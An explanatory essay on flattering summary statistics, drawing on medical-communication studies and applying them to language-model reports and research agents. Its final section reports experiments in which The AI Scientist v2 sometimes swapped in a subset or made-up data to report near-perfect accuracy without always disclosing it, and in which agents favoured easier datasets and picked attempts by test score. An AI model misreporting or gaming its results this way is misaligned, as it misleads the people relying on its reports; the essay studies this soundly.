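# Flattering summary statistics in model-written analytical reports

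## One result, several summary statistics

A summary statistic is a single number that represents many measurements, such as an average, a percentage change or a win rate. Most results have several correct summary statistics, which can leave very different impressions. A flattering statistic is correct but makes a result look better than it would under the statistic the reader needs to make a decision. Doctors, statisticians and philosophers have argued about such statistics for decades, mostly those from drug trials.

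The same argument applies to reports written by software. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Given a spreadsheet and a request, it writes a fluent analysis. A research agent is a language model that runs code and experiments over many steps and writes up the results. A model grader is a language model that scores another model's output, either to evaluate it or to supply the reward in its training. Any report from such a system involves choosing which accurate numbers to present, and those choices may or may not lean towards the more impressive ones.

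Suppose a company tests a new support tool on 1,000 tickets that each take 300 seconds with the old one. The new tool is 6 seconds faster on 700 tickets and 10 seconds slower on the other 300. Its win rate, the share of tickets on which it is faster by any margin, is 70%, and its median saving is 6 seconds. It saves 4,200 seconds on the faster tickets (700 × 6) and loses 3,000 on the slower ones (300 × 10), which leaves 1,200 seconds saved across 1,000 tickets. The mean saving is therefore 1.2 seconds per ticket, or 0.4%. "Faster on 70% of tickets" is true, but a manager who hears only that could easily expect a noticeably shorter queue, which a 0.4% saving will not deliver.

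If the tool instead adds 20 seconds to each slow ticket, its win rate is still 70% and the median saving is still 6 seconds, but the total saving is now 4,200 − 6,000 = −1,800 seconds, so the tool adds an average of 1.8 seconds per ticket. The tool adds time overall once the average loss on slow tickets passes 14 seconds, and the win rate stays at 70% whether the loss is above or below that point.

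### Definitions and formulas

Let x₀ be the baseline (the starting or comparison value) and x₁ the new value. The absolute difference is x₁ − x₀, in the original units. The relative change is (x₁ − x₀)/x₀. The absolute difference equals the relative change times the baseline, so a reader told only that something fell by half cannot tell how much it fell. Steve Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz of Dartmouth compare a relative change reported without its baseline to a half-price coupon that might be for a diamond necklace or for chewing gum. The Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting the findings* (2017) repeats the comparison for journalists.

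If a new system lowers an error rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, the relative change is −50% and the absolute difference is 0.2 percentage points. For outcomes that either happen or don't, medical researchers also use the number needed to treat, 1/|p₁ − p₀|, where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates. Here it is 1/0.002 = 500, so the new system avoids one error per 500 cases.

The relative change also depends on which outcome the writer counts. Accuracy in this example rises from 99.6% to 99.8%, a relative gain of about 0.2%, which the writer could also report as "errors halved". *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of a standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, explains that counting the non-event instead of the event only flips the sign of the absolute difference but can greatly change the ratio of the two rates. The chapter's rule of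 thumb, to count the less common state, is sensible, and it produces the larger-sounding number for a system that is nearly always right.

The number needed to treat also has problems. *NNTs and NNHs* (Root and Smeeth, 2017) starts from the finding that statins cut the relative risk of vascular events by about 20% across a wide range of patients. For people with a ten-year risk of 1%, that is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, so 500 of them must take statins to prevent one event. For people with a risk of 20%, the reduction is 4 points and the number is 25. The statistic therefore depends on the population and the period as well as the drug. It is also hard to interpret when the effect is near zero, because it is infinite for a treatment with no effect. In a trial of physiotherapy for sprained ankles, the share of patients who recovered well was 6 percentage points higher with treatment,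 with a confidence interval from −3 to 15. Expressed as numbers needed to treat, that interval runs from one extra recovery per 6.7 patients out to infinity and back to one patient worse off per 33.3. Root and Smeeth note that "five fewer per 100 people" is just as tangible, avoids the inversion, and prompts readers to ask what the comparison is.

A standardised effect size divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation, so that results on different scales can share a unit. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes the usual labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) as arbitrary, and gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with an effect of only 0.1. The analyst also chooses which standard deviation to use. When both options face the same items, as in the ticket test, the analyst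 can divide by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which gives the version that determines win rates.

The win rate needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can change the result greatly. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a common one, (wins + ½ ties)/comparisons, to compare passages of text, and reports the average gap in the judge's 1–5 scores separately. If a new system cuts the error rate on 1,000 cases from 0.4% to 0.2% by fixing two of the old system's four errors and making no new ones, it has two wins, 998 ties and no losses. Its win rate is 50.1% if ties count as half-wins and 100% if they are dropped.

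| Statistic | Formula | Error rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, no new errors | Ticket tool, 10-second losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | x₁ − x₀ | 0.2 points fewer | 1.2 seconds saved |
| Relative change | (x₁ − x₀)/x₀ | errors down 50% | time down 0.4% |
| Number needed to treat | 1/\|p₁ − p₀\| | 500 | does not apply |
| Standardised effect size, paired | mean difference/SD of differences | 0.04 | 0.16 |
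| Win rate | (wins + ½ ties)/comparisons | 50.1% | 70% |

### How a tiny gain wins almost every time

Suppose the paired differences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The new system wins whenever the difference D is above zero. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, and D > 0 becomes Z > −μ/σ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The normal curve is symmetric, so the probability of that is Φ(μ/σ), Φ being the share of the standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Hence

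win rate = Φ(μ/σ).

The ratio μ/σ is the paired standardised effect size, which has no units. With a mean gain of 0.1 points on a 100-point test and a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the new system wins 97.7% of the time. With a mean gain fifty times larger, at 5 points, and a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is 0.5 and the new system wins only 69.1% of the time.

The standard deviation of the differences, σ, is often small when the two systems resemble each other. It equals √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores and r is their correlation. If s₁ and s₂ are both 10 and the scores are uncorrelated, σ is 14.1, and a system that scores 2 points higher on average wins 56% of comparisons. If r is 0.99, as it might be for two versions of one program that score poorly on the same items, σ is 1.4, and the system with the same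 2-point advantage wins 92%.

Lakens gives an example with ten invented ratings for each of two films, averaging 8.7 and 7.7. If twenty people each rated one film, the chance that a random rating of the better film beats a random rating of the other is 79%. If the same ten people rated both films, the chance that a person prefers the better one is 93%, even though the ratings are identical. In the raw pairs, eight people preferred the better film and two were indifferent, so the share who preferred it is 80% if only outright wins count, 90% if ties count as half-wins, and 100% if ties are dropped.

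Averaging has a similar effect. Suppose a new system gains 0.1 points per item on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across items. It wins on 58% of items. Comparing averages over independent runs of 100 items cuts the standard deviation by a factor of ten, to 0.05, so the system now "wins 97.7% of runs". The longer runs give better evidence that the gain is real, but the gain is still 0.1 points.

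The formula holds only when the differences are roughly normal. The ticket tool's differences have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 7.3, so the formula gives a win rate of about 56%. The actual win rate is 70%, because the distribution is lopsided, with many small gains and fewer, larger losses. In such cases, a reader can't work out the mean from the win rate, even if they know the spread.

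### Which figure a decision needs

Let b be the value of avoiding one error and c the extra cost per case of the new system. Each case then brings an expected benefit of b × (p₀ − p₁) at a cost of c, so switching pays if

p₀ − p₁ > c/b.

In *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making*, Jäntgen sets out this condition for choosing between a medical treatment and its alternative, following Sprenger and Stegenga's *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*. The left side is the absolute difference, so the relative change enters only after it is multiplied by the baseline. If an error costs $50 to fix and the new system costs 5 cents more per case, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points, and a fall in the error rate from 0.4% to 0.2% clears it. At 20 cents more per case, the threshold is 0.4 points, so the same fall is too small even though "errors halved" is still true, and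 a system that made no errors would only break even.

In Jäntgen's example, a treatment multiplies the chance of a good outcome by 1.25, and the gain must reach a threshold of 10 percentage points to justify using it. At a baseline of 50% the gain is 12.5 points, so the treatment is worth having; at 30% it is 7.5 points, so it isn't. She also cites the Heart Protection Study, a large trial of the cholesterol drug simvastatin, which found an 18% relative reduction in coronary deaths and an absolute reduction of 1.2 points, but reported only the 18%. She prefers absolute measures for this choice, with one exception. If the two options cost the same, the threshold is zero, so any improvement is enough and a ratio can show which option is better. Jäntgen thinks this is rare in medicine. It may be more common in software, where swapping one model for another at the same price can be a one-line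 change.

The practical effect also depends on the number of cases. With the new system, a clinic that handles 1,000 cases a year avoids two errors, and a payment company that handles ten million avoids 20,000. The baseline can matter too, even to a reader who knows the absolute difference. Higgins and colleagues remark that an increase of two percentage points may be trivial from 58% to 60% but important from 1% to 3%.

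Comparing two separate reports is harder. One vendor may cut errors by 0.2 percentage points and another by 0.3, each against its own previous product. If the first started at 0.4% and the second at 0.9%, their new error rates are 0.2% and 0.6%. Jäntgen shows that neither absolute differences nor ratios are enough to choose between treatments from different trials without some knowledge of the baselines. The buyer needs the two final error rates, measured on comparable cases.

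The ticket tool's decision-relevant figure, meaning the figure that would change what a reader does, depends on the decision. If retraining staff costs the equivalent of 2 seconds per ticket, the relevant figure is the mean saving of 1.2 seconds, which is too small to justify the switch. If a contract fines the company for each ticket over 305 seconds, the relevant figure is the share of tickets over the limit, which rises from zero to 30%. If the company earned a fixed fee each time it answered before a rival using the old tool, the size of the margin would not matter and the right figure would be 70%.

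### The case for relative measures and win rates

Relative measures often apply better to patients with different levels of risk. A doctor can use the 20% statin figure to work out the benefit for a patient whose risk is 5% (one point) or 12% (2.4 points), while an average absolute reduction from a trial fits only patients like those in the trial. Applying an absolute figure to the wrong group can even give an impossible result. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, a 10-point reduction applied to people whose initial risk was 7% leaves them with a risk of −3%.

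Cochrane, which publishes the handbook, therefore recommends that reviewers pool trials as ratios and then convert the pooled result to absolute terms with a stated baseline. There is broad but not conclusive evidence that ratios are more consistent across trials. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane's library. They measured how much of the variation between trials went beyond chance, using both absolute differences and ratios. By this measure, absolute differences varied more than ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and less in 10% to 15%. The measure is uncertain when trials are few or events are rare, and Zhao and colleagues offer the result as support for the claim rather than proof.

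An absolute figure can also make a large benefit look small. In *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, Hoefer and Krauss (2021) imagine a traveller with a 1.5% risk of catching a disease that kills or disables for life. A vaccine would remove 80% of that risk, but her doctor describes this as a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, which sounds negligible. Hoefer and Krauss conclude that researchers should report both absolute and relative measures wherever feasible, as medical reporting guidelines also recommend.

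Hoefer and Krauss disagree with Jacob Stegenga, who wants absolute measures always and relative ones only sometimes. Stegenga had called the bone drug alendronate barely effective because it lowered hip fractures from 2% to 1%. Hoefer and Krauss reply that the trial was designed to study spine fractures, which fell from 15% to 8%. Stegenga, in *Red herrings about relative measures*, answers that they misrepresent his work and neglect its fundamental arguments. Whoever is right, the relative reduction was close to half for both kinds of fracture, but the absolute reduction was seven times larger for spine fractures, so a writer who must give absolute differences can still choose which outcome to report.

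Win rates are useful where outcomes have an order but no common unit. In heart trials, a death is worse than a hospital stay, but there is no agreed number of stays that equals one death. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution. The analyst pairs every treated patient with every control patient, and the one who lived longer wins. If neither died while both were under observation, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins, and if neither went to hospital, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the treated patients' wins divided by their losses. Essays, summaries and chat replies pose much the same problem, because a judge can often say which of two is better but not by how many points.

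The win ratio leaves out ties, which can inflate it. Pocock and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the drug empagliflozin in which most patients in both groups survived without a hospital stay for heart failure. The win ratio was 1.25, but the share of wins minus the share of losses was only 1.9%, equivalent to a win rate of about 51% if ties count as half-wins. A trial of a heart-valve procedure in much sicker patients had a win ratio of 1.87 and a difference of 26.8%. Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting the difference beside the ratio. Readers can also misread the ratio. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* cites a drug with a win ratio of 1.70 that reduced risk by 20% to 30% according to conventional analysis.

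Win rates are also less sensitive to outliers than means are. If a clock left running overnight added 40,000 seconds to one ticket, the ticket tool's mean saving of 1.2 seconds would become a mean loss of nearly 39 seconds, but the win rate would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The win rate is the better guide when the outlier is a recording error.

This robustness is a problem when the outlier is real. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) damaged a random 5% of text-generation systems' outputs by appending long random strings. The damaged systems fell to near the bottom of the ranking under two measures of distance from the correct text, but a ranking built from pairwise wins hardly changed. Levtsov and Ustalov see this partly as an advantage of pairwise comparison, because it can still identify a strong system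 that makes rare large errors. They also advise using several metrics, because a 5% failure rate can be a substantial difference. That difference matters even more to a buyer whose losses come from the worst 5% of cases.

### A test for a flattering statistic

None of these statistics is flattering in itself. A true figure in a report is flattering for a given reader and decision if, read with the text around it, it makes the result look better to that reader than the figure relevant to the decision would.

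Reporting the 70% misinforms the reader equally whatever the writer's motives. A marketing team may pick it deliberately, an analyst may pick it because the software printed it first, and a language model may pick it because many reports in its training data present results that way. The choice can therefore be assessed without knowing the writer's intentions, which is useful with language models because their intentions, if they have any, are hard to establish.

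The surrounding text counts because it can supply the missing piece. "Errors halved, from 0.4% to 0.2%" passes because the reader can work out the absolute change. "Errors halved" alone fails for the buyer with the 20-cent system. If the baseline for a headline figure appears only in an appendix, whether the figure passes is a matter of judgement. For a win rate, the missing piece is usually the mean difference, or the typical size of a win and of a loss. The 1.2-point figure misled the traveller but wasn't flattering, because it made the vaccine look worse. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate in severe malaria* criticises a trial for leading with a relative reduction of almost 50% when the absolute reduction was 1.9 points, because the relative figure "looks more impressive but is less useful in practical terms". *Systematic reviews experience major limitations in reporting absolute effects*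 (2016) notes that the size of the number affects the judgement of clinicians and patients.

One flattering figure is weak evidence that a writer prefers flattering figures. To show that preference, an experimenter would need many results, some where the relative figure is more impressive and some where the absolute figure is, and would need to find that the writer tends to report the more impressive one. A writer who always gives percentages has a habit rather than this preference, since percentages will flatter some results and undersell others.

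The same "70%" could also be fabricated or misattributed. A fabricated figure has no source, because nobody ran the comparison. A misattributed figure is real but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. For example, the tool won 70% of the time in a pilot on billing questions, and the report gives that as the result for all tickets. Recomputing the figure from the right data exposes both faults. If a research agent did the work, a reader can check its execution log, which records the commands it ran and the results it got back. Neither check exposes a flattering statistic, because the figure is correct.

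Selective reporting and p-hacking concern choices made before the writing. Selective reporting means choosing which outcomes, metrics or runs to report after seeing the results, as when the company measures speed, customer satisfaction and reopened tickets, then reports speed because it came out well. If an analyst tries dropping long tickets, then weekends, then new staff, and reports whichever version reaches statistical significance, that is p-hacking, and the significance test no longer has its usual meaning. A flattering statistic can arise through selection, when a writer computes both the mean and the win rate and keeps the better-looking one, but it can also arise without selection, when the writer computed only the win rate.

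Spin is a matter of wording and emphasis. "The tool transforms response times" is spin even with the 1.2 seconds printed directly underneath. Choosing a statistic is also a way of emphasising something, so the border between spin and a flattering statistic is blurred, but a report can présent a flattering number in sober wording or a fair number in breathless wording. Overgeneralisation stretches a finding past the cases that support it, as when a result from 1,000 tickets at one company becomes "AI tools speed up customer service". Replacing the 70% with the mean saving would not fix the scope of that claim.

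## How readers respond to relative and absolute figures

A flattering statistic does harm only if it changes how readers judge a result. Medical researchers have tested for this effect since the early 1990s by showing different people the same trial result in different formats and comparing their judgments.

### One drug trial in four versions

Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) ran such an experiment by post with 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital. Each participant received one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an invented trial comparing an old drug with a new one. The table shows the share who rated the new drug as more effective. The figures come from I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a news report for doctors.

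| Description of the result | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Deaths: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Every row describes the same two deaths avoided per 100 patients. Perneger and Agoritsas used the people who saw all three figures as their benchmark, and against it the death rates caused almost no distortion. The relative reduction raised favourable ratings by 24 percentage points among doctors and 18 among patients, while the survival rates lowered them by 18 and 20 points. Survival rates are also absolute figures, but a two-point difference looks smaller beside 94% survival than beside 6% mortality, so an absolute format does not guarantee a balanced impression.

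The benchmark is the judgement people reach when they see all the figures, so the comparison only identifies which single format leads to that judgement. It doesn't test whether readers were correct, because the new drug did save more lives and anyone who called it more effective was right in every version.

The effect can itself sound larger or smaller depending on the figure used. The relative format multiplied the odds of a favourable rating by 4.4 compared with full information, while the share of doctors giving one rose from 70% to 94%, an increase of about a third.

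Perneger and Agoritsas expected doctors to be less swayed by the relative figure than patients, because doctors should notice that it lacks a baseline. They found no significant difference between the two groups in any format.

An experiment from 1993 suggests how the error arises. In a hospital waiting room, 470 patients were asked to choose between two equally effective drugs for a hypothetical serious disease, one with its benefit stated in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. The drug described in relative terms was chosen by 56.8% of patients, and the other by 14.7%. Only 15.5% correctly had no preference. Further questions suggested that patients ignored the underlying risk of the disease and treated it as 100%. Someone who makes this mistake reads "deaths reduced by a third" as 33 fewer deaths per 100 patients, when the reduction in the trial was two per 100.

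### How large the effect is

The gap is sometimes small. *Measured enthusiasm* (Naylor, Chen and Strauss, 1992) surveyed 100 doctors at Toronto teaching hospitals. Half saw three results from a heart-drug trial as absolute differences, and half saw them as relative reductions. On an 11-point scale from "harmful" to "very effective", the relative versions scored higher, but never by more than 0.6 points. Both groups also rated a statement that 77 people had to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack. This scored 2.3 points lower than the same data as a relative reduction and 1.8 points lower than the same data as an absolute difference. Most of the 2.3-point drop was therefore between the absolute difference and the number of people treated to prevent one heart attack, although each figure is the reciprocal of the other.

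Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, covers 35 studies and 83 comparisons. Readers found relative reductions more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81) and perceived them as larger by 0.41 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.79). If the scores are roughly normal, a random reader of the relative version is more persuaded than a random reader of the absolute version about 68% of the time.

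The same review found little or no difference in how well readers understood the two formats, although the interval is wide (0.02, from −0.39 to 0.43). A comprehension test could therefore miss the effect, since readers may understand both formats equally well and still be more impressed by one.

Later and larger reviews also find that relative differences influence people more than absolute ones. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers over 100 studies. The size of the effect is less certain. It varied a great deal in a meta-analysis of 31 experiments, and how each study worded its relative and absolute figures explained much of the variation.

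Some reported effects are large enough to matter in a clinic. *What do we know about communicating risk?* cites research in which few patients with high blood pressure would have refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction. The share who would have refused was 23% when they saw an absolute reduction, 32% when they saw a number needed to treat, and 56% when they saw their personal probability of benefit.

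Readers may misjudge a relative figure even when they also have the baseline. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial about statins, cites a review of studies that gave readers the baseline risk, in which percentages with and without treatment still produced more accurate perceptions than relative reductions did. This is a reason to write "from 0.4% to 0.2%" even where a reader could work out the second percentage.

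### Benefits in one format, harms in another

A relative figure makes a harm look bigger too, so a writer who wants a treatment to look good would use relative figures for its benefits and absolute figures for its harms. Researchers call this mismatched framing. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, varied the two formats independently in a survey about a preventive therapy that lowers the risk of heart disease and raises the risk of breast cancer. With no figures for either disease, 66.8% of respondents recommended taking it. The answers that Hembroff and colleagues report for the four combinations were:

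| Share who recommended the therapy | Heart disease risk "reduced by more than half" | Heart disease risk falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer risk "doubles" | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer risk rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 62.8% | 42.9% |

Among 10,000 people, the therapy prevents 30 cases of heart disease and causes one case of breast cancer. When both the benefit and the harm were given as absolute figures, 42.9% of respondents recommended the therapy. Giving the benefit as a relative figure and the harm as an absolute one raised that share by 20 percentage points. The format of the harm mattered most. When the benefit was relative, replacing "doubles" with absolute figures for the harm nearly tripled the share who recommended the therapy. The format of the benefit had a less consistent effect. When the harm was described with "doubles", slightly fewer respondents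 recommended the therapy if the benefit was relative than if it was absolute.

An engineering report has the same structure when it gives speed gains as percentages and new failures as raw counts. Its readers may not react as strongly, because "breast cancer risk doubles" is more frightening than "timeouts double."

### Stated choices and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. None of the comparisons in Cochrane's review measured behaviour, and the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality partly because it relied on substitute outcomes. They were also unsure whether relative figures help people make decisions that fit their own values.

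In experiments on doctors, the choice between relative and absolute figures had its clearest effect in simple scenarios. The effect shrank or disappeared when the risk of harm, the cost of treatment or the doctor's own experience was also involved. Real decisions usually involve all three, which is a further reason for caution.

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* describes a more realistic experiment. For about a day in March 2019, the BBC News website randomly showed visitors one of two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. In one version, eating mushrooms lowered the chance of a diagnosis by 50%. In the other, about nine in 100 frequent eaters had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 people who rarely ate them. The experiment still relied on a survey linked at the end of the article, so the people who responded may differ from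 those who read only the headline.

These experiments compared relative reductions, absolute differences and numbers needed to treat, and none tested a win rate. Readers may well overestimate the margin behind a win rate, much as the clinic patients overestimated the benefit of their drug, but this is an inference from a different statistic.

### How often human authors do this

Medical authors often give only relative figures, which readers find more persuasive. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics*, a critique of how researchers present the benefits of cholesterol drugs, cites a review by Schwartz and colleagues of papers in the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 68% of the papers, the abstract gave only the relative figure. Many gave no absolute risk anywhere.

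That 68% could reflect habit as easily as a wish to impress, because the relative change is a bigger number than the absolute difference for any fall in risk. Mismatched framing, where an author uses one format for benefits and another for harms, is better evidence of a preference because a single habit would not produce it. It is not proof, since benefits and harms often come from different analyses with different conventions.

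Spin is harder to count because someone has to judge the wording. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* counts it whether "intentional or unintentional", much as the test for a flattering statistic doesn't depend on motive. The study builds on earlier findings of spin in published trial reports by looking for it in press releases and the news stories that follow, where many people first hear of a trial.

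### Readers of model-written summaries

The UC San Diego press release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* said that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The figure comes from a 70-person experiment in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract makes the same claim.

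Participants who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. The press release and the abstract used the wrong unit, "32% more likely", which would mean a rise from 52% to about 69%. This makes the effect look smaller than it was.

The selection of summaries makes the effect on purchases look larger than it would be across all summaries. In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that participants saw only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, tested four models on 1,000 Amazon reviews, and about 4% of each model's summaries made that change. If the other 96% had no effect on purchases,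 a 32-point effect in 4% of cases would average about 1.3 points. The true average could be lower, because some summaries were less positive than the review and might put buyers off.

For GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models, 7% to 8% of summaries were less positive than the product review they summarized, and a similar share were more positive. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 24% were less positive and 11% were more positive. The most common change in every model was from positive to neutral. On this evidence, the models often altered a reviewer's tone but had no general tendency to praise the product.

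The published paper reports an overall rate of changed sentiment of 26.42%, up from 21.86% in the earlier version. The rate rose because the published version added two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the sentiment more often than most of the original four. The overall rate combines product reviews, where the six models averaged about 22%, and news interviews, where they averaged about 30%. The press release, however, gives 26.5% as the rate for reviews. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

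Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, about 15% of pairs would appear to change sentiment even if no summary changed it (1 − 0.92²). That is close to the measured rate on reviews for three of the first four models. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a summary repeats much of the review's content, so labelling errors probably account for fewer changes than this, but how many is unknown.

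The choices in the purchase experiment were hypothetical, and brevity may account for part of the gap because the summaries were shorter than the original reviews. The same participants would have paid only 4.5% more for a product after reading the positive summary, which is far less striking than the headline result. The reviews also contained opinions, so the models were changing tone and emphasis rather than choosing between statistics.

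One peer reviewer objected that without human-written summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models distorted reviews more than people would. Alessa and colleagues accepted the point but replied that companies use models on a scale human summarisers could never match, so the models' error rate should be judged on its own.

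## Experiments on which metric a model reports

A model that analyses data chooses a metric, or way of scoring the result, as well as a tone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran the closest thing so far to a controlled test of that choice. They tested whether either of two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, reports the metric that makes its result look best. Both agents plan a machine-learning project, write and run the code, and produce a finished paper.

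### Two metrics with equal claims

On a familiar task, a system might pick a metric simply because most published papers use it, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a string of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether a string's correct label is "accept" or "reject". The system has to build a classifier that learns the rule from 20,000 labelled strings, then report the classifier's performance on 10,000 test strings.

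They also invented two metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to strings with more distinct shapes:

SWA = Σ sᵢcᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the number of distinct shapes in string i, from 1 to 4, and cᵢ is 1 if the classifier is right about that string and 0 if it is wrong. If a classifier gets a one-shape string right and a four-shape string wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its SWA is 1/5, or 20%. Colour-weighted accuracy, CWA, does the same with colours. Nothing in the task makes shapes more important than colours, so neither metric has the better claim.

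On clean data the two metrics nearly always agree. To separate them, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of 30% of the test strings that had all four shapes, so that a correct answer on those strings counts as an error. This lowers SWA more than CWA. In another version they did the same to strings with all four colours. With clean labels, a simple classifier scored about 95% on both metrics. In the shape version it scored 68.03% on SWA and 71.45% on CWA, and in the colour version it scored 66.62% on SWA and 61.63% on CWA. The instructions gave 70% as the best earlier score, so in the shape version a classifier like this one would beat that score on CWA but not on SWA.

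Luo and colleagues ran each system ten times with each set of reversed labels and each order of the metrics in the instructions. The table shows how many runs reported each metric on the test data.

| System | Named first | Better-looking metric | SWA only | CWA only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | CWA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | SWA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
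| Agent Laboratory | CWA | CWA | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | CWA | SWA | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | SWA | CWA | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | SWA | SWA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | CWA | CWA | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | CWA | SWA | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

In 25 of the 80 runs, the system reported exactly one of the two metrics. It gave the better-looking one in 13 runs and the worse-looking one in 12, about the split expected if how a metric looked had no effect on the choice. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system selected favourable metrics.

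The order of the metrics mattered much more. Agent Laboratory reported SWA alone in all 20 runs where SWA came first, and usually reported both metrics when CWA came first. It never reported CWA alone, so it wasn't just reporting whichever metric came first. The asymmetry remains unexplained.

In one comparison, Agent Laboratory did drop a metric more often when that metric was unflattering. When the instructions named CWA first, it dropped CWA in three of the ten runs where CWA looked worse and in none of the ten where CWA looked better. A difference this large would occur fairly often by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21).

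The AI Scientist v2 reported neither CWA nor SWA in 16 of its 40 runs. It used substitutes such as the F1 score (another measure of classification accuracy), the training loss or a metric of its own. The instructions partly invited this, because they told the system to use metrics "like" CWA and SWA, although they later asked for test results on "the provided metrics". Luo and colleagues do not report whether the substitutes looked better. Some probably did, because the training labels were clean and a training loss would not reveal the poor test scores.

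The null result is weaker than it sounds, because Agent Laboratory usually had no scores to compare when it chose a metric. In the runs that named SWA first, its logs show that it chose the metric while planning the project. It could have switched later and didn't, but a system that keeps its first choice of metric may never compare the two results. The sample is also small, at ten runs per condition. A system that reported only the flattering metric in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten runs (0.75¹⁰).

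### Easy datasets and high test scores

In the same study, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets, each a version of the symbol task, ranging from very easy to very hard. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled their order and asked each system to choose four. In half the runs, the system also saw the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 project plans without seeing those scores. It named datasets in 308 of them, and 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of datasets. When it could see the scores, it named datasets in 350 plans, and 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth. The share from the hardest fifth fell from 23.3% to 15.9%.

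Luo and colleagues read this as a bias towards easier datasets. The system clearly responded to the scores, but flattery isn't the only explanation. Without the scores, it had only meaningless names to go on, so an even spread of choices was almost inevitable. The instructions also asked it to justify its choice by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which would push a human researcher towards easier datasets too. Easy datasets also flatter the accuracy figure more than the margin over earlier work, because a high record leaves little room for improvement. They would be an odd choice if the aim were to impress by beating the record.

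Agent Laboratory did not choose datasets by difficulty. It picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice with the scores visible, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without the scores.

In a related test for cheating, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which caps legitimate accuracy at about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data for training. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy between 97% and 100% after replacing the supplied data with a subset or data it made up. The papers did not always disclose this, and Luo and colleagues found such faults easier to detect from logs than from papers. Because the number came from a different dataset, this is closer to misattribution than to a flattering statistic.

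The systems most clearly favored good-looking results when choosing between finished experiments. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set for one final measurement. If they choose between versions by test score, the winner's test score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance on new data. Both systems pick the most promising attempt in an internal scoring step that has access to the test scores.

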